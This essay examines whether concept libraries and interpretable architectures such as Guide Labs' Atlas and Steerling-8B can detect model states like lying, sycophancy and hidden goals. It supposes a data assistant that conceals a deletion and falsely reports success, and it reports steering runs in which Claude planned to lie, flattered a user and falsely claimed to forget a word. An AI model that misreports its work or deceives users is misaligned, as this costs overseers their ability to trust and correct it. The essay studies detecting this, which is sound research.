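# Can topic-level concept libraries represent intentions, beliefs and deceptive states?

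## What a concept label can name: topics, statements and states

A concept library is a fixed list of named concepts that researchers use to label passages of text or the internal activity of a language model. A developer can use the labels to check what a model learned from and to supervise or redirect what it computes. The largest library built for training a model, Guide Labs' *Atlas*, contains 33,732 concepts, nearly all topics. A topic label, such as "orbital mechanics" or "fraud trials", describes what a passage is about.

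Safety researchers mostly want to know whether a model believes what it tells a user, what goal it is pursuing, and whether it has guessed that the conversation is a test. These are states of the model while it computes, rather than topics, and a model could be in any of them while it writes about orbital mechanics. A list of topics could still be useful for detecting them. Models learn about lying largely from texts about lying, so the same internal machinery might be active when a model processes text about lying and when it lies. Experiments that test this share a small set of tools.

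### From activations to labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. In a large model, one of these lists may hold 10,000 or more numbers, which makes it a point in a space with that many dimensions. Much of the research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a model represents several concepts together by adding their directions, and the second is that it represents a stronger presence of a concept by going further along its direction. The review finds good support for the claim that some concepts work this way, but cites models in which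 others do not. A model can also represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a direction. Researchers collect texts, label each one "yes" or "no" for some property, run the model on them and record the activations. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for the activations x of "yes" texts and low for the rest, and the weights w are the direction. Because someone has to label the examples, a probe can find only properties that researchers already thought to look for. It will also pick up whatever separates the two groups, so if all the dishonest examples concern used cars, the probe may well detect used cars instead of dishonesty. Even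 a probe that detects the right property shows only a correlation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the model's output.

The usual measure of a probe or other detector is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. For example, four lies and five honest answers can be paired in twenty ways, and if the lie gets the higher score in seventeen of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't determine how high a score should be before an answer is flagged as a lie. If lies are rare enough, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still produce mostly false alarms.

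A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no marked examples. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few ingredients out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE approximates the activations x at one token by

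x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + aᵢ).

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, which may be zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises every active feature, so the network learns to use few of them. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, so it may have left up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of its features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

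An SAE produces numbered features without names. There can be millions of them, too many for people to read through, so a language model writes descriptions called automatic labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model is shown sampled documents on which a feature is active to various degrees and asked for a description of ten to twenty tokens. A model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on texts, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also gives the labelling model the words that a feature makes more or less likely in the output, and allows it to answer that the feature is uninterpretable.

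In the usual procedure, a label describes passages of text. Even if a feature tracked a state of the model being studied, such as doubt about its own answer, the labelling model would receive only excerpts and would have to base the label on something they have in common.

Steering can test whether a label based on texts also describes what a feature does to the model's output. Researchers add the feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model is writing, and observe what changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, as expected from the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a feature of a small Qwen model at different strengths while asking the model questions about itself.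 The feature had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" from its top texts, which fitted it at its ordinary strength but did not describe what the direction does. The model gave its disclaimer in 87.5% of answers without steering and in none at the strongest positive push. At half that strength, it replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

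### Three things called deception

The label "deception" can refer to a text about deception, a text whose writer is deceiving someone, or a model that is deceiving someone.

A news report of a fraud trial is about deception and full of words like "misled" and "forged", so any reasonably good topic label for deception will apply to it. But the reporter is telling the truth, and so is a model that summarises the report accurately.

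A scam email, by contrast, may contain no word about deceit, only a friendly notice that an account will close within a day unless the reader confirms a password. An attentive reader can often tell from the text and some knowledge of the world that the writer is being deceptive, so an annotator could in principle label the passage something like "deceptive message". That label would describe more than the passage's subject, since it depends on what the writer is trying to do.

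Suppose a model working as a data assistant deletes two hundred rows by mistake, registers the loss, and tells its user that it has processed every record. If it had deleted nothing, the same sentence would have been honest and true, so no label computed from the sentence alone can separate the two cases. An annotator with the full session log could see both the deletion and the false report, but could not always tell concealment from oversight, because a model that had failed to notice the deletion might leave the same log. Whether the report is a lie depends on the model's state when it writes the report, and the place to look for that state is the activations.

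The three kinds of deception also occur in other combinations. A model that drafts a scam email for a course on fraud awareness writes deceptive text without deceiving anyone. A model asked to summarise the fraud trial can deliberately misstate the verdict.

Many of the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet have alarming names. The texts that most strongly activated a feature for "biding time / hiding strength" were lines about patient avengers and weak armies. One of the top texts for "treacherous turns" was a complaint about platforms that introduce advertising once they dominate a market. These passages are about deceit and betrayal, or show a character practising them. A feature for scam emails was closer to deceptive writing. When it was held at ten times its maximum, the model wrote a plea for a million dollars instead of refusing as it usually does. But the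 user had asked for an email requesting money, so the user was not the target of the scam.

In one steering run, setting a secrecy feature to five times its maximum made the model plan, in its reasoning scratchpad, to lie to the user and keep a secret. So a feature named from ordinary text can push a model into deceiving. But a monitor would need the feature to be active whenever the model deceives, which this result does not show. Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They add that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals, since the feature may be active just because the model is explaining that it is harmless.

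They also looked at a case in which the model misled a user without any steering. They asked it to forget a word, and it said that it had, although it has no means of doing so. They noticed that a feature labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active just before the answer; its top texts included a sentence about a man in "a terrible quandary". When they held this feature at twice its maximum, the model produced the word and explained that it could not forget. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also worked. This was a single prompt, and it doesn't establish that the model was hiding a view about its own memory. Still, few people would have listed the label that led the researchers to the false answer as a warning sign for lying.

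*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that it may be hard to distinguish features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it, but notes that a crude method that flags both could still be useful because it would catch the causes. How useful depends on how often the model encounters deception in its ordinary work. A detector that flags every crime story, for example, would be of little use in a newsroom. The argument also assumes that the detector responds to both the recognition features and the causal mechanisms, which has to be shown case by case.

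### Chalmers: from concepts to attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a list of active concepts is not enough for safety. He calls the study of which concepts a system uses conceptual interpretability, and says that safety also requires propositional interpretability. A proposition is what a statement expresses, and it can be true or false. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or intending to make it true.

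He argues first that a list of active concepts does not determine which statement a system is representing. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He then argues that the statement does not determine the system's attitude towards it. A system might represent the statement that members of some group are often denied loans because it believes this, has it as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument, and the consequences of these attitudes differ enormously.

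Concepts for rows, deletion and reporting would probably be active in the data assistant whether it was about to confess or cover up. In a lie, the model asserts a statement it believes is false. Deception in the fuller sense also involves the aim of getting the user to believe that statement. Adding more topics to the list does not capture how the statement, belief and aim are related.

Chalmers would prefer thought logging, in which a second system takes the computational facts about an AI and prints out its attitudes as they occur. In his toy chess example, the log records a goal (winning the game), a judgement held with 80% confidence (that a certain queen move will win), a further goal (making that move), and then the action. A complete log is impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the most significant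 attitudes, or only those active at the time. Logging only active attitudes fits the tools described above, because they read activations and will not find a standing belief that is stored in the model's weights but not in use.

None of this requires a machine to have a mind. Chalmers accepts "generalized" attitudes, such as those of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

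He assesses the existing methods against this standard. Probes can identify statements. Researchers trained a model on the board game Othello and built a probe for whether there is a black tile on a given square. When they changed the activations to correspond to a white tile, the model's moves changed accordingly. But a standard probe covers one statement at a time, and training it requires knowing when the statement is true. That is manageable for a game board but much harder for goals, because researchers usually lack independent information about the system's goals.

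SAEs do better on openness because they produce features nobody thought of in advance, and Chalmers is impressed by them as a display of conceptual interpretability. He imagines running one continuously beside a model to log its active concepts, as a step towards logging thoughts. But he considers SAEs badly suited to identifying propositions. He writes that it is "out of the question" that every proposition has its own feature, so a method would have to identify how the model combines concepts into statements. Work on how models bind a name to a country is only a beginning. He also does not find it obvious from the published work that SAEs encode attitudes such as goals and probabilities.

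Chalmers adds that a system can be sycophantic, telling users what pleases them instead of what it has reason to think true, without activating the concept of sycophancy or even having it. Sycophancy is closer to a character trait than to something one thinks about. He nevertheless takes the sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to be active when the model is being sycophantic. The examples that Templeton and colleagues give are narrower. The texts that activate the feature most strongly show characters flattering others, including in a toast to the emperor Nero. The researchers also tested the model with a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model politely told the user that the saying was old, but with the feature turned up fivefold, it hailed the user as a genius. The experiment shows that turning up the feature can produce flattery,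 but leaves open whether the feature is active when a model flatters without steering, so an inactive sycophancy feature would be weak evidence of candour.

Chalmers does allow that some features may correspond to statements, such as one said to encode that a piece of code is unsafe. Others may correspond to attitudes; a feature might encode the model's own uncertainty. The best support for statement-like features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is probably a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, the model predicted an error message, and when they turned it down on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. The feature therefore looks much more like the statement "this code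 contains an error" than the topic of programming mistakes.

The possibility matters more for monitoring than for thought logging. A full log has to pair every attitude with its content, because a marker for wanting is uninformative unless one knows what is wanted. An alarm can work without the content. A feature that meant only "the model is now asserting something it holds to be false" would be worth having even if it didn't identify the falsehood. A concept library could include such a feature if someone had thought to define it and could supply correct examples.

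Supplying correct examples raises an older philosophical problem. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract written in response to Chalmers, recalls W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson's argument that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit everything an agent does equally well. If beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation assigns, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts for a log to recover, and the log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that one must either give up this view or find constraints strict enough to single out one interpretation. Experimenters have mostly avoided the problem by instructing a model to lie, or training it to have a particular goal, so that they know the answer before they look inside. However, a model lying on instruction may not resemble one that lies for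 reasons of its own.

Most experiments concern a few states. The most studied are lying, which means stating what one believes to be false, and strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to reach some outcome. Researchers also study belief itself, because without some access to what a model believes, they can't tell a lie from a mistake. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is in Chalmers's terms a belief about its own situation. Sycophancy is a character trait, and such traits may involve no particular thought. The last state is a hidden objective, a goal that researchers have trained into a model and that the model does not disclose when they ask.

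## Atlas: a library made almost wholly of topics

Guide Labs, the company behind Atlas, wanted to choose a model's concepts before training the model. Its paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, presents both the library and Steerling-8B, the model trained on it. The paper first defines a concept as a "human-understandable topic", then widens the definition to any coherent unit of meaning that people recognise, which can include sarcasm, a formal tone or step-by-step reasoning. Something counts as a concept if an expert with enough context could tell that it is present in a piece of text.

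A model's state can matter even if it fails that test. For example, an expert who reads the data assistant's false report sees a routine status update. Timing is also a problem, because the company wrote every concept's name and description "before any model exists", when there were no model states to describe.

Earlier libraries represented states no better. Luo and colleagues (2024) made a dictionary of 40,000 concepts from the most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, an old standard collection of American English, and used GPT-4 to write sentences illustrating each word. Words like "believe" and "want" are presumably included, but a sentence that illustrates "believe" is about somebody's belief, and a model can process it without believing anything. Sun and colleagues (2025) used small sets of concepts for particular tasks, such as world, sport, business and technology for sorting news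 stories. Guide Labs considers these labels good but far too narrow for training a general model. It objects to the dictionary because single words miss ideas that take several sentences to express.

Atlas also avoids using SAE features as its library, because they aren't guaranteed to mean anything to people or match the topics in the training text. That is a reasonable worry, but a library made from text can't pick up a state of the model that leaves no trace in the text, which an SAE could in principle do.

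### Tagging one passage at a time

Guide Labs started with 6.6 million documents: web pages, academic papers and encyclopaedia articles, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. It split them into 44 million chunks, adding sentences to each chunk until it reached 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, where one idea tends to take more space. It used chunks instead of whole documents because a long document often contains several unrelated ideas, and labels for the whole document tend to only summarise it.

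Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight language model, then filled in a form for each chunk. The form for a web page had fields for the main topic, purpose, tone and minor details. For a chunk explaining how a Pokémon game improves the odds of meeting a rare "shiny" creature, the model entered "gaming" and "shiny-mechanics" among the main topics, "how-to" among the purposes, "neutral" among the tones and "streaks" among the details. The company chose this model mainly because it kept to the format. If even 1% of the answers for the 44 million chunks had been malformed, about 440,000 would have been unusable.

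This step produced 10 to 15 tags per chunk, or about 500 million in total, of which 14 million were distinct. Only about a million of those occurred more than 15 times. The aim was completeness, because later steps could merge duplicates but could not restore a concept that Mistral had never tagged.

States start to be lost at this step because a chunk of 150 tokens is little more than a hundred words, and much of what would reveal a state lies outside it. In the data assistant's log, the deletion might fall in one chunk and the false report in another. A reader of both chunks could at least suspect a lie, but nothing in the second chunk alone would have led Mistral to enter anything except data processing and progress reports.

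The purpose field is the best evidence that Atlas was meant to go beyond topics. One of the five properties Guide Labs lists for a good library is that it captures tone, formality "or even communicative intent". Intent is a state, though only the writer's. If Mistral recognized a scam email, the form would allow it to enter "phishing" as the purpose.

The published examples of purpose tags include "how-to", "storytelling", "research-reporting" and "mythological-summary", all things a writer does openly. A scammer also has a purpose but writes the email to hide it, so a tag based on the surface of the text would probably record the pretended purpose, such as an account notice. The fifty most frequent tags include several purposes, among them "research reporting" and "information sharing", but none refers to persuasion or deception.

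### Sorting tags by the meaning of their words

To turn 14 million tags into a usable list, Guide Labs first ran each distinct tag through an embedding model, which converts a phrase into 768 numbers so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together. It then grouped the tags with k-means, a standard clustering method. For a chosen number of clusters k, the method looks for centres μ₁, …, μₖ that make the sum

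Σₜ minⱼ ‖eₜ − μⱼ‖²

as small as possible, where eₜ is the embedding of tag t. Each tag then belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. With too small a k, unrelated ideas share a cluster, and with too large a k, one idea is scattered over several. The company tried values from 100 to 100,000 and settled on 80,000.

Some clusters made no sense. The paper's example is "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which have little in common except their spelling. To filter such clusters out, Mistral rated the coherence of sets of ten tags, drawn from the middle of a cluster, from its edge or at random, on a scale from 1 to 10. A cluster passed if it scored at least 9 for the middle tags, 8 for the random tags and 7 for the edge tags. By the count Guide Labs gave when it first announced Atlas in December 2025, 17,443 clusters failed and 62,557 remained.

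Mistral then read 50 to 100 tags from each surviving cluster and wrote a label of one to six words with a one-sentence description. Many of the results were near-duplicates, so the company merged them. It embedded the labels and descriptions, linked each concept to any of its 20 nearest neighbours that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups. A language model wrote one new label for each group. The first pass left about 39,000 concepts. One or two more passes, each with a looser standard of similarity, reduced these to just over 33,000.

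The embedding model received only the tags, not the passages they came from. If Mistral had tagged both a court report and a scam email with "deception", both tags would have mapped to the same point in the embedding space, and the distinction between text about deceit and text that is itself deceitful would have been lost. A more specific tag for the email, such as "deceptive message", would have been more likely to preserve the distinction, but it would probably have been embedded close to the tags for deception as a subject, and the merging step is meant to remove such small differences.

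In one of Guide Labs' worked examples, an intention gets lost even though the text states it outright. The passage retells a Mesopotamian myth in which the farmer Enkimdu and the god Dumuzi both seek to marry the goddess Inanna, while her brother tries to talk her into marrying Dumuzi. Almost everything in it is somebody's wish or plan. Mistral's tags included "goddess-suitors", which still implies some desire. The concept for that tag is "Divine Feminine Figures", described as "divine feminine attributes and symbolic representations". The other four concepts given for the passage are "Mythological narratives", "Ancient Mesopotamian studies", "Divine being classifications" and "Interpersonal disputes". A reader with only these five labels would learn that the passage involves gods and a quarrel, but not that anyone wants to marry.

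After completing the library, Guide Labs arranged it by the Library of Congress Classification, which American libraries use to shelve books by subject. The concepts occupy about 2,600 of the scheme's 6,517 places. Science has 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences 15% each, and medicine 8%. More than 3,700 concepts belong to analysis, geometry and algebra. The company points out that these shares follow from the training text and don't reflect a view about which fields matter.

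The classification came last and removed nothing, so it doesn't explain why states are missing, but it does show what kind of list Atlas is. A cataloguer shelves a history of fraud by its subject, whether or not the historian is honest. A scheme designed for this has no place for honesty as a property of the writer, so a concept for lying would have to go with the books about lying.

### What a missing label means

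The tags covered only the 44 million sampled chunks of a training corpus with about 11 billion chunks and 1.5 trillion tokens. To label the whole corpus, Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, the annotator, with about 0.6 billion parameters. The annotator turns each chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers and takes its dot product with a similar vector for each content concept. The dot product is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. Linear classifiers assign the few labels that are not about content.

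The company used its existing tags to label the training examples. For example, if one of a chunk's tags belonged to a cluster within the concept "Orbital mechanics", the chunk received that concept as a label. The company selected about 2.9 million of the 44 million chunks, favouring those with rare concepts, and held back 597,000 of these for testing.

These labels are positive-only. A label means that the concept is present, but a missing label means "unknown" rather than "negative", in Guide Labs' words, because nobody recorded absences. If only the positive labels counted in training, the annotator could achieve a perfect score by assigning every concept to every chunk. The company therefore added a second term to the training objective, which penalises confident predictions where there is no label. Missing labels are also a problem in testing, because the usual measures count it as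 an error when the annotator correctly finds a concept that Mistral overlooked.

The method is probably good enough for topics. Few passages are about orbital mechanics, so a chunk without that label is nearly always a true negative, even if nobody has checked. Lying is harder, because a classifier for lies also needs statements known to be honest, and positive-only labels don't provide any. If Atlas had a label for lying, the chunks without it would include both honest text and lies the tagger had missed, which would tend to be the more convincing ones.

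### The 126 labels that are not content

The annotator chooses from 33,732 labels. About 33,606 of these are content concepts from the clustering. The other 126, less than 0.4% of the total, are roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 that Guide Labs calls "alignment-relevant". They came from lists the company drew up in advance. For each list, a language model received a chunk and picked the relevant categories.

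The eight alignment-relevant labels are the obvious place to look for deception or hidden goals, but the paper's account of the library and its appendix on Atlas don't name them. According to the software page for Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the model comes with a file that maps each concept's number to a description. If the company has published the names, they should be in that file.

In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), alignment in practice means preventing the model from answering harmful requests, for instance about explosives, chemical agents, self-harm or manipulation. If the eight labels follow the same usage, they mark dangerous content, which is again a topic. Even if one of them is "deception", it would also fit a truthful report of a fraud trial, because the language model only had to decide whether a category was relevant to the text.

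Some labels do describe what a writer is doing. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* gives "politeness" and "apology" as examples, next to "legal" and "medical". An apology is an act, and a reader can usually recognise one in a short passage. But the label "apology" fits sincere and insincere apologies equally well, so it doesn't indicate whether the person is sorry.

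In March 2026 the company released a second library, which has more labels of this sort. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes it as having 16,790 concepts and covering about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Guide Labs counts 12,786 concepts for content, 587 for tone and 31 for the purpose or format of a document. The remaining 3,386 are for named people, places, organisations and the like. Unlike the first library, this one has no group for alignment. The examples of purpose are "news report", "tutorial" and "short announcement", so communicative intent, one of the first library's stated aims, is now covered by a short list of genres.

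The number of tone labels has grown from 80 to 587, and an average chunk now has 14.73 labels, 6.90 of them for tone. Many tone labels carry little information. Monson reports that "matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58% of chunks and "Informational" to 79.82%. Both labels would normally apply to a competent lie too.

Guide Labs concedes in the conclusion of its paper that it fixed the library to "topics mostly describing the content of training document segments". It calls this a first choice that others can improve on, and expects later libraries to be adaptive. It also hopes that developers will one day monitor the concepts behind an agent's decisions and correct them while the agent is working. To do that, they would need labels for what the agent is trying to do. Whether anyone could produce such labels for a whole training corpus is a separate problem.

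### What the validation measured

Most of the evidence for the quality of Atlas comes from an automated judge. The judge read a chunk and some of its labels, then scored each label from 1 to 5 for how strongly the concept was present. Guide Labs counts a score of 2 or more as a success. In the judge's instructions, a 2 means that the concept is "tangentially related" to the text or mentioned only at a surface level. The company defends this low bar by saying that it wanted to catch minor details as well as main themes.

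By this standard nearly everything passes, so the averages are more informative. The concepts that chunks had inherited from their tags averaged 3.50 over 12.2 million chunk-concept pairs. The annotator's predictions for the held-out chunks averaged 2.94, just below the score for "moderately present". The lower figure matters more because the annotator labelled the whole training corpus. Guide Labs had earlier reported annotator scores mostly between 3.5 and 4.3, but those were for chunks used to train the annotator. The paper suggests that positive-only training and caps on the number of labels per chunk explain the drop.

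Mistral, which had written the tags, rated the clusters and named the concepts, was also the judge. If it couldn't recognise a scam when tagging, it was unlikely to detect the missing tag when judging. In any case, it scored only the labels a chunk had, so missing labels didn't lower the score. People checked small samples of 50 chunks and gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so its scores at least weren't too generous.

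The judge's instructions also favour topics. A concept scores 1 if the text uses related words "without actually being about that concept", and 5 if the text discusses it explicitly or has it as a core theme. But the judge is supposed to count concepts that a passage demonstrates subtly too, so a scam email could get a decent score for deception. The reported averages, however, pool all kinds of concepts, and the eight alignment-relevant labels have no separate score.

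Guide Labs recognised that a language model may approve of a fluent label that means nothing to people, so it also ran a study with human annotators. They didn't read any passages. For each concept they saw a list of words that are unusually common in the chunks with that label. The measure is called lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

Here P(w | c) is the frequency of word w in chunks labelled with concept c, and P(w) is its frequency in all chunks. For example, if "orbit" makes up one in 200 words in the chunks on orbital mechanics and one in 20,000 overall, its lift is 100.

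In the first phase, nine annotators looked at the word lists for 100 concepts, chosen to cover the branches of the library classification. They made up a name for each list and rated how clearly its words belonged together. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of the responses, a borderline case in 27% and mostly noise in 17%.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well various names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and the names people had written in the first phase averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from other concepts scored lower, averaging 2.72 when the other concept's label was close in meaning and 2.08 when the other concept was a neighbour in the classification. When an Atlas label was compared with a human name for the same list, the Atlas label had a 62% chance of being rated higher.

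So the names are good, at least for these 34 concepts. The comparison slightly favored Mistral, which had named each concept from dozens of tags, while the people writing the competing labels had only the word list. But it is still fair evidence that the Atlas concepts aren't just meaningless clusters with plausible names. The Atlas labels also had a larger advantage where the word lists were clearer, as one would expect if the names describe something real.

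The study tested whether concept names fit the concepts' words, and a correct label for a state such as deception could fail that test. Suppose Atlas had a concept that picked out scam emails because they are deceptive. Its highest-lift words would be something like "account", "verify", "password" and "expires". Annotators would sensibly call this "account security" and give "deceptive messages" a poor score. A concept for news about fraud, with "misled" and "forged" among its words, would pass easily.

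## Steerling-8B: where an unlabelled state goes

Guide Labs used the Atlas labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that breaks every prediction down into concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. As far as the published descriptions show, its concept library has no label for an intent to mislead. The model could still develop a state that represents this intent, because people who want to mislead choose their words differently, and tracking the intent would help the model predict those words. To monitor that state, a developer would have to know where in the model to look.

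The design is a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which a model's predictions pass. In the original 2020 version, a network predicts named concepts from its input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. For example, a bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, and then compute the species from them. No list of named concepts is complete enough to predict all text this way, so later versions for generative models added a set of unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss. Steerling-8B has named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder.

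### Splitting a word's score

Steerling-8B writes by filling in blanks. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order, with the earlier blocks as context. At each position, its 32 layers produce a hidden state h, which is a list of 4,096 activations. An ordinary model passes h straight to the output layer, which takes the dot product of h with a vector W_y for every token y in the vocabulary. The result is the token's score, or logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Guide Labs inserted a concept module before this step, which rewrites the hidden state as

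h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σ uⱼUⱼ and ε = h − k̂ − û.

Here kᵢ is the activation of known concept i, a number between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is the direction that the model has learned for it. The known concepts are the 33,732 in the library. The uⱼ and Uⱼ are the activations and directions of 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model forms without labels. The remainder ε is whatever the two sums leave out. Because the output layer only takes dot products, each token's logit splits in the same way:

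ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y.

If the known concepts contribute 3.0 to the logit for "processed", the discovered concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the logit is exactly 5.0. The known concepts' contribution is itself a sum of one term per concept, kᵢKᵢᵀW_y.

The three parts always add up to h, because the remainder is defined as the difference between h and the two sums. This would be true even if every Kᵢ pointed in a random direction. Guide Labs recognises that such a split could be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the remainder accounted for most of h. Training therefore has to make the concepts meaningful, since the formula doesn't guarantee it.

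An intent to mislead could be in a discovered concept or the remainder, or it could leak into a known concept with a harmless-sounding name. It could also take effect in the layers before the split and never appear as an entry.

### What the losses do to it

The labels apply to chunks, but the activations belong to single tokens. To compare them, Guide Labs combines the activations of concept c over a chunk into one score:

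k_chunk = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ).

For a chunk of three tokens with activations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the activations were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that the concept is present on at least one token. The concept loss then compares the score with the label y, which is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 if it doesn't:

L_concept = −Σ [y log k_chunk + (1 − y) log(1 − k_chunk)].

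With natural logarithms, a score of 0.64 gives a loss of about 0.45 if the label is there and 1.02 if it isn't. So the loss treats a missing label as a "no", although in Atlas it only means that nobody knows whether the concept is present. Small activations also accumulate across a chunk, so an activation of 0.01 on each of 150 tokens gives a chunk score of 0.78. To keep the loss low, the model has to keep a concept's activation very close to zero throughout a chunk that lacks its label.

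Even if someone added a label for lying, the loss would train the model to switch that concept off whenever the annotator missed a lie. Without the label, the loss has no unit to train for lying. It affects the model's representation of lying only indirectly, by penalising known concepts that become active where their own labels are missing.

That penalty discourages concept leakage, in which a known concept carries more information than its name describes. In Guide Labs' example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. The split would report the concept's effect on each logit correctly, but a reader who relied on the name would misunderstand the cause of that effect. Similarly, a concept for data processing could become slightly more active when the data assistant was covering up its deletion, and the attribution would still show "data processing".

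In chunks that do have the label, the concept loss also lets activations carry extra information. Once a single token's activation is close to 1, the chunk score is close to 1 whatever happens on the other tokens, so the pattern on those tokens can carry information while barely increasing the loss. To limit this leakage, the company replaced the model's own activations for known concepts with the labels during training, every time at first and later half the time, because the labels can't carry extra information from the model. But there are no labels when people use the model, so the company phased the replacement out during mid-training, the final 150 billion of the 1.35 trillion training tokens.

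A trial with a smaller model of about 1.5 billion parameters suggests that the danger is real. The company measured how well the words that a concept promotes match its name, on a scale from 1 to 5. When it kept replacing activations half the time, the average rose to about 3.7. When it reduced the replacement to zero early in training, the average stalled near 2.6. Without the replacement, training to predict text seems to pull concepts away from their names. Steerling-8B's final average was 3.77, which is reassuring about the names but doesn't rule out leakage, since a concept can promote words that match its name and still carry other information.

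The reconstruction loss does the most to bring an unlabelled state into the discovered concepts. It trains them to reproduce what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the concepts that the labels say are present:

L_rec = the average of ‖û − (h − k̂_labels)‖² over masked tokens.

This target includes anything in h without a label. However, the loss is a squared distance, so lowering it depends mostly on capturing whatever makes up a large part of h. Missing a state that moves h only slightly adds little to the loss.

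Storing a separate direction for each of the 101,196 discovered concepts would take a lot of memory, so Guide Labs builds them all from 256 shared directions. Any sum of discovered concepts therefore lies within a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. Any part of a state that is outside this subspace, and that the known concepts don't express, ends up in the remainder. Sharing directions made the set about 15 times smaller, but in a small-scale trial it also reduced the share of the logits that went through concepts from about 90% to 80%.

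A further loss penalises discovered concepts for varying together with known ones, which could help a monitor distinguish a model that is deceiving from one that is writing about deception. If a discovered concept for misleading people also tended to be active in passages about fraud, training would favour a version without that overlap. But the loss removes only linear overlap, and it would also discourage a concept from tracking a real tendency of the model to deceive mostly about certain topics.

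These two losses adjust only the part of the module that computes discovered concepts, not the 32 layers. They can help the discovered concepts capture a state that the model has already formed, but they can't make the model represent that state more clearly. The company also randomly drops some of the remainder during training, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, so that the model learns not to depend on it. This makes a state that is useful for choosing words more likely to end up in a concept, though possibly the wrong one.

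### Why the last layer is a poor place to look

If discovered concept j has activation uⱼ, it adds uⱼUⱼᵀW_y to the logit of token y, so each concept direction pushes the same words up and down in every conversation. Hiding a deletion would favour "processed", while stealing a password would favour "verify", so no single direction at this point could produce both lies. The earlier layers must already have combined the intent with the situation and turned it into a preference for particular words before the split. Some trace of the intent may survive in the final hidden state, because each layer passes information on to the next, but only the output layer uses it there.

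Guide Labs promises correct answers to specific questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a logit, and explicitly does not claim to explain every neuron or attention head. That limit is reasonable for a method that explains word choice, but it is serious for a monitor of intentions, because most of the computation that could involve an intention is outside what Guide Labs claims to explain.

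Guide Labs' method for naming discovered concepts makes a surviving trace hard to recognise. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the team computes which tokens a concept's direction promotes most and names the concept if those tokens have a recognisable theme. It found concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken Unicode characters, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages. These are real discoveries, since nobody had asked the model to learn them, and several aren't topics.

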